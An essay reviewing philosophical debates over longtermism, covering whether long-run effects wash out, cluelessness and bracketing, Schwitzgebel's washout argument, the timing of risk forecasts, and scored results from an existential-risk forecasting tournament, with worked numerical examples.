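Most decisions have nothing to do with extinction. In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad argues that the long-run effects of our options outweigh their short-run effects in far fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. One reason is that large effects rarely last. Economists compared heavily and lightly bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam and found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption half a century after the bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

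These studies compare one area with another, so they can't detect effects that the areas shared, such as those of ending the war. Other studies have found effects that seem to last. The slave trade may have lowered trust in the African regions it hit hardest, and the plough may have shaped gender roles. Thorstad replies that such findings are few and disputed, and that in most of these cases the short-run effects were also huge.

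Thorstad's second reason is washing out, meaning that possible good and bad effects largely cancel when we know little about either. He uses the same weighting formula as Webb to explain why weak evidence should barely move us from a prior centred on zero. Forecasters have almost no track record over centuries, except in a few sciences such as astronomy, and many refuse to forecast that far ahead.

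The third reason is that people can only choose options they have thought of. Perhaps there are seventeen children somewhere whose sight, if doctors saved it on the right days, would change the course of history for the better. A donor with $5,000 for preventing blindness doesn't know who they are and is choosing among half a dozen charities, which are much less likely to include one with an outsized effect on the far future.

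Thorstad grants that longtermism may be right about the Space Guard Survey, a $70 million effort that has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. The benefits of survival can last, astronomers can predict orbits, and Congress knew what it could fund. Thorstad puts the cost at about $7 per future life saved, even on a low estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> future lives, but his figures imply about $42,000. He assumes one large impact every 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact would cause extinction, so the survey would save about 1,700 lives in expectation over a century. Getting $7 requires leaving out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact in that century.

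At $42,000 a life, the survey would save fewer lives per dollar than the best global health charities, which Thorstad says can save a life for several thousand dollars. With a hundred times as many future people, it would cost $420 a life and save far more per dollar than those charities. So even in the case that Thorstad picks as favourable to longtermism, whether the survey is the better use of money depends on how many future people one expects there to be.

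This is consistent with Greaves and MacAskill's narrower claim, which is about the most important decisions, but it counts against longtermists who extend the view to everyday choices. Forecasting remains the central problem for both views. David Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss it in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an entry in an essay competition about the book, Bernard and Vivalt emphasise nonlinear dynamics and incomplete data as obstacles to forecasting decades or centuries ahead.

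### What the ability to adjust changes

Tarsney and Thorstad don't cite Millner and Heyen, whose result seems to answer washing out only in some cases. The government that can keep revising its payroll tax can use good short-run forecasts in place of long-run ones, so poor long-run forecasts may not matter. A donor judging a grant made today can't do the same, because once the money is spent, a better forecast can improve only what the donor does next.

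Millner and Heyen's rule also determines how long a choice's influence lasts, because each new choice keeps a share *a* of the old one. If two decision-makers receive the same forecasts but start one unit apart, their expected targets are the same, so their choices differ by *a* after one step, a<sup>2</sup> after two, and a<sup>n</sup> after *n*. In the running example, with α = 3, only 0.4% of the original difference remains after ten steps.

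The same number determines how far ahead the decision-maker needs to look. The weight on a target *t* steps away is proportional to (aβ)<sup>t</sup>, so targets *n* or more steps away get a share (aβ)<sup>n</sup> of all the weight she puts on expected targets. With β = 0.95:

| Adjustment cost α | *a* | Share of today's change left after 10 steps | Share of forecast weight on targets 10 or more steps away |
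|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.008% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.4% | 0.24% |
| 8 | 0.72 | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 45% | 27% |

The last two columns differ only by the discount factor, β<sup>10</sup>. When adjustment is easy, the decision-maker hardly needs long-run forecasts, but today's choice also hardly influences later ones. Today's choice lasts when adjustment is very difficult, so she has to care about the distant targets it will have to fit. A longtermist who wants to change the far future is looking for choices that last, and short-run forecasts are the poorest substitute for long-run ones when making those choices.

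The model behind this derivation assumes that a choice affects later periods only through the next choice, but in reality its consequences can outlast it. If a government repeals a law that allowed more carbon emissions, the carbon already emitted will still be in the air. Fading influence can also be useful. The decision-maker moves away from her old choice because she expects a different one to do better, and this corrects her mistakes as well as undoing her successes.

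The result is more useful to a funder who gives money in stages. A foundation that reviews a deworming programme every year can use each new survey to decide whether to continue. Short-run forecasts of the programme's effects may be good enough for that decision, and the foundation doesn't need to know in year one what the programme would achieve in year twenty. But each payment has its own effects on the far future, which the foundation has to estimate with the forecasts it has when it pays.

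## Cluelessness, irreversible loss and the assessment of existential-risk work

A foundation that reviews its deworming programme every year keeps learning about the health and income of the people it treats, but it may still have no idea whether the programme's effects over the next ten thousand years are good or bad. If so, it is clueless in Greaves's complex sense, and Millner and Heyen's result is little help. Their decision-maker knows what she is aiming at and how much she loses by missing it. She has a definite probability for every target and gets new evidence about future targets each period. Someone facing complex cluelessness can't tell whether a choice brings the goal nearer.

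### What a better forecast leaves open

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) represent this predicament with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In their example, a donor chooses between bednets and a charity that grants wishes to very ill children. The nets are worth 10 to the child they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. Future generations gain 50 if natural resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The probability that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but it could be anything from 20% to 80% if the donor pays for the nets, which affect population growth.

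The wish is then worth 6 overall, and the nets are worth anything from −60 to 30. One option counts as better only if no probability in the range makes it worse, so the donor can't rank them. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30%, but then the nets could never be better for future generations, and the donor wouldn't be clueless about them.)

More accurate forecasts of malaria deaths would make the figure of 10 more certain but would not narrow the range of probabilities. The nets are better than the wish if the probability of running out is below 36%, so the donor needs evidence that puts the whole range on one side of 36%. In this example, a near-term benefit above 76 would also settle the choice, but longtermists think the real far-future stakes are far more lopsided.

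Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's co-authors, answered a question about this in a forum discussion, Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026). Even if AI made people much better calibrated over a few years, DiGiovanni saw no reason to expect this to carry over to far-future effects with the precision needed. DiGiovanni doesn't think cluelessness is incurable in principle, and guesses that we are getting slightly better at long-run prediction.

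### Would preventing extinction help?

Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that nobody can justifiably believe that anything we do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years ahead. This would apply even to preventing extinction, which longtermists usually treat as clearly good. Schwitzgebel uses "washout" to cover both cluelessness and shrinking expected effects, and gives three arguments for his claim.

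One argument is about infinity. On a straightforward reading of current physics, the universe never ends, and chance fluctuations eventually produce new galaxies. Raising a hand today moves particles that will later affect those galaxies, so almost every action has infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. Infinity minus infinity has no defined value, so an action's expected value is undefined even if this cosmology has only a 0.1% chance of being true. This problem affects anyone who adds up all consequences without a cut-off, including a donor who defends bednets that way. Schwitzgebel's remedy is to ignore the very distant future. A longtermist who cites ignorance to exclude only what happens after the last stars burn out has to explain why ignorance doesn't justify an earlier cut-off.

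The argument from cluelessness matters more for existential-risk work. Suppose humanity is almost certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years. Suppose also that Earth is worth X a year with people and other species, X/100 with only the other species, and X/200 after a catastrophe that kills everyone and damages the planet. Over a billion years, the total would be about 5 million X if humanity carried on until the catastrophe, but 10 million X if people peacefully stopped having children now, because the other species would keep an undamaged planet.

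Suppose a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise frightens the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction per century from 2% to 1.9%. Even counting the 5% risk, the war would raise humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%.

Schwitzgebel recommends neither course. He argues that such stories are as easy to invent as the longtermist's, and that we have no good way to choose between them. Their conclusions certainly depend on fragile numbers. If humanity has even a 0.6% chance of surviving the full billion years, continuing is better than dying out, though Schwitzgebel would answer that a gentler intelligent species might evolve in our place. If the war has a 10% chance of killing everyone instead of 5%, it lowers humanity's chance of long-run survival rather than raising it.

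Richard Yetter Chappell (2022), in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, had already answered an earlier blog post that used the nuclear example. Chappell thinks a war would be more likely to destroy knowledge than to teach wisdom, and notes that two years of a pandemic had done little to make countries prepare for the next one. Chappell also argues more generally that saving and improving lives normally helps, because it makes humanity richer and better at solving problems, so anyone who expects it to do harm in a particular case should explain why.

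Schwitzgebel said in the comments that technology is plausibly why extinction is a bigger risk in the twenty-first century than it was in the seventeenth. Chappell agreed that some technologies add risk and said we should assess them one by one. Chappell's approach seems right for ordinary health and development work, where stories of harm are unusual. It is less reassuring about existential-risk work, much of which deals with the technologies that Chappell treats as exceptions.

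Schwitzgebel's own position is hard to maintain, though. In the 2023 draft, he accepts that the stakes are so large that even a slight tilt, such as 50.1% good to 49.9% bad, would be enough for the longtermist. So either the possibilities balance exactly, which is difficult to defend, or expected-value reasoning fails here. The argument would be stronger with a range of probabilities that includes both good and bad results, and in a footnote he suggests treating the two stories as complex cluelessness. He also concedes that if we could obliterate the Earth, it would be reasonable to expect a much worse billion-year future, so his doubt is about the actions actually available to us.

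The remaining argument is that far-future benefits are negligible even if we can guess their sign. If an action's intended influence has a 50% chance of ending each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is below one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Schwitzgebel also tries more favourable numbers. Suppose that, if we survive the next 10,000 years, there is a 1% chance that humanity nearly eliminates existential risk and locks in good values, and that the risk of losing all this is then 1% per million years. Even this success, once achieved, would have only a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years.

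But nearly all of the value comes before the billion-year mark. If the rate of nullifying events is 1% per million years, the good state lasts about 100 million years on average, and a 1% chance of that is a million expected years. At ten billion people per century, this makes 100 trillion people, the figure Greaves and colleagues started from. If the rate is 50% per century, the influence lasts about 144 years on average. So the dispute is about Tarsney's rate of nullifying events, and a cut-off at a billion years barely affects it. Schwitzgebel suspects that the sensible cut-off comes much sooner, somewhere after a thousand years, but he needs the argument from cluelessness to defend that.

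### Acting without a verdict

Kollin and colleagues propose "bracketing", in which the donor sets aside the effects they are clueless about and decides based on the rest. In their preferred version, the donor looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom there is a clear verdict. In the bednet example, that group is the two children. The nets are worth 10 to them and the wish is worth 1, so the donor buys nets. There would be no clear verdict if future generations were added, so the donor leaves them out. Since we are generally more clueless about distant effects than near ones, Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes over longtermist ones.

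Kollin and colleagues think cluelessness applies to extinction too. Even if extinction is clearly bad and permanent, we may not know which actions make it less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and invite a first strike. Research on new pathogens could help someone build a bioweapon, and publicising a catastrophic risk could give bad actors ideas. Greaves and MacAskill had denied that any plausible range of probabilities is wide enough to undermine their case for longtermism. Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident, partly because there are surely possibilities that nobody has thought of.

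Bracketing may undervalue learning over time, which is Millner and Heyen's subject. Kollin and colleagues admit that their rule for a series of choices may not recommend gathering information that could end the cluelessness, even when doing so seems obviously right. Bracketing may also give no answer in practice. Buying bednets will probably be good for some far-future people and bad for others, and focusing on different groups can then favour different choices.

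Much of the recent debate has taken place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good. There, DiGiovanni (2026) defends a stronger conclusion in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*. He argues that impartial concern for total consequences never justifies preferring one action to another, because our picture of the far future is too crude and incomplete. A competition that August invited people to refute this and drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 and had not significantly changed their minds. The panel was hardly neutral, since two of the three judges, DiGiovanni and Clifton, had co-written *Bracketing Cluelessness*.

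The winner, Elliott Thornley, found that even a clueless person can rule some actions out. Suppose action A is worth 10 on one admissible probability and −10 on another, B is worth −10 and 10, and C is worth −1 on both. C can't be ranked against A or B, but tossing a coin between A and B is worth 0 on both probabilities, so it beats C. One judge, whose comments Aldred and Tremlett print, liked the argument but thought that being best on a single admissible probability is weak support for an action that looks terrible on another.

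The entry closest to Millner and Heyen's theme is *The Learning Trap* (2026), which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote and Dan Pandori, a software engineer, submitted. In its main simulation, an agent makes 500 choices. Each time, it can pick one of ten projects of unknown value, about half of which are harmful, or do nothing. An agent that picks at random among options it can't rank soon learns which projects work, and scores about as well as one with precise probabilities. An agent that does nothing whenever it can't rank its options never acts, so it never learns. But when an agent chooses only once and gets no feedback, acting on its best guess does no better than tossing a coin.

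DiGiovanni replied that the argument never favoured doing nothing, and that learning of some new considerations is far easier than learning of every consideration that could reverse the verdict. We also don't know how long we have to learn. Pandori fairly objected in return that if bad short-run forecasts would strengthen the case for cluelessness, good ones ought to weaken it. They should weaken it a little, but the simulated agents see the value of what they did, whereas we can't observe the effects of our actions in the year 3000.

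### When the warning comes too late

Extinction also rules out the later adjustments that Millner and Heyen's result depends on, so a forecast has to come early enough for people to act before the disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost 100. A defence that fully prevents it costs 20 and takes ten years to build. Without a forecast, the expected loss is 10, so the defence isn't worth building. With a perfect ten-year forecast, you build only if the disaster is coming, which costs 2 in expectation, so the forecast saves 8. A perfect one-year forecast saves nothing, because it leaves no time to build. If a rushed defence, also costing 20, could halve the loss, the one-year forecast would save 3.

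How much lead time a forecast needs to give depends on how long the response takes. A ten-year forecast that never misses a real disaster but gives a false alarm in 20% of the safe cases still saves 4.4, compared with 3 for the one-year forecast with a rushed defence. If the false-alarm rate is 30%, the ten-year forecast saves 2.6, and the one-year forecast is better. A faster response would also help. A standing team that could finish the full defence within a year would raise the value of the one-year forecast from 3 to 8, so the team would be worth up to 5.

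Now raise the loss to 1,000. The expected loss is 100, and it is best to start building at once, without any forecast. A perfect ten-year forecast would save only 18, by avoiding unnecessary defences, and it would still save only 18 if the loss were a billion. The one-year forecast is worthless again, because waiting for it and then rushing would cost 52 in expectation, compared with 20 for building now. So the more a longtermist thinks is at stake, the less the choice depends on knowing when disaster will strike. What matters is whether the defence works, and whether it could make things worse. (A funder who can afford only one of several defences still needs to know which hazard is the most likely.)

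### A near-term claim and a long-term claim

Existential-risk work aims to prevent extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The case for it depends on a near-term claim, that a given action lowers a particular risk, and a long-term claim, that humanity's survival would be better than extinction and would last. Short-run forecasting can inform the near-term claim but not the long-term one.

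Greaves and colleagues estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system would save lives at $400 each. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one in two million saves 4,000 lives in expectation, at $5 million each. On the near-term claim alone, then, the system costs far more per life saved than the best health charities. Adding the long-term claim reduces the cost per life by a factor of 12,500, to $400.

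The near-term claim can still justify some work without appeal to the far future. Schwitzgebel supports much of what longtermists recommend, including taking AI risk and climate change seriously, because it is plausibly good over the next thousand years. But the warnings about deterrence and bioweapons count against the near-term claim, because they are doubts about how people will react within years or decades. Evidence about those reactions could reduce these doubts.

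The near-term claim is unusually secure for asteroids. Astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and the effect of pushing an asteroid follows from physics, so predicting its path comes close to predicting what a deflection would achieve. The prediction has to come early enough to build and launch the deflector. Sharper predictions in the final weeks might help people evacuate the area threatened by a small asteroid, but evacuation wouldn't help against one that threatens everyone. A survey also has little scope to backfire, since it involves only observation.

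Pandemic warning fits Millner and Heyen's result better. Health agencies can respond within weeks or months and adjust as an outbreak develops, and outbreaks are frequent enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. A warning helps only if laboratories and factories can act on it in time, so preparedness serves the same purpose as the standing team. Greaves and colleagues suggest that work on new or engineered pandemics may be even more cost-effective than asteroid defence. But past outbreaks are a weaker guide to an engineered one, and some projects are more likely to backfire than others. Monitoring sewage for viruses, for example, is much less likely to help a terrorist than creating new viruses to study them.

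Climate mitigation takes a long time to work, so a forecast of next year's temperature comes too late to undo decades of emissions. The near-term claim doesn't depend on that forecast, since climate models predict the global effect of emissions fairly well. For the long-term claim, Greaves and colleagues argue that warming could slow economic growth indefinitely and cause permanent losses such as extinct species and dead coral reefs, so the claim here doesn't rely on warming killing everyone.

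In the exchange with Chappell, Schwitzgebel mentioned people who think warming is good in the long run because it could prevent an ice age tens of thousands of years from now. Chappell called this baseless speculation, since anyone alive by then should be far better at managing the climate. That is a good reply, but it also weakens the longtermist's case against warming. If our descendants can manage the climate so well, they may also be able to reverse much of today's warming, and then that part of the harm won't last. The extinction of species is a safer example of lasting harm.

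### What scored forecasts show

The largest test of forecasters on these subjects is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Some were subject experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-run predictions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

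Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The median of all their forecasts was much better than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success is little reassurance about extinction, because a forecaster who always predicts no change will be right until an extinction happens.

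Both groups underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

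The Forecasting Research Institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100, including existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A funder therefore can't choose between a high and a low estimate of extinction risk by looking at who did best on the first 38 questions. The test is weak, though, because the questions covered only three years and the participants differed little in skill, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Even a strong correlation would have shown only that good short-run forecasters tend to agree about extinction, and they could still be wrong.

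More questions resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to test whether accuracy over five to eight years correlates with any particular view of existential risk. So far it has mostly scored state forecasts, but a funder also needs counterfactual ones.
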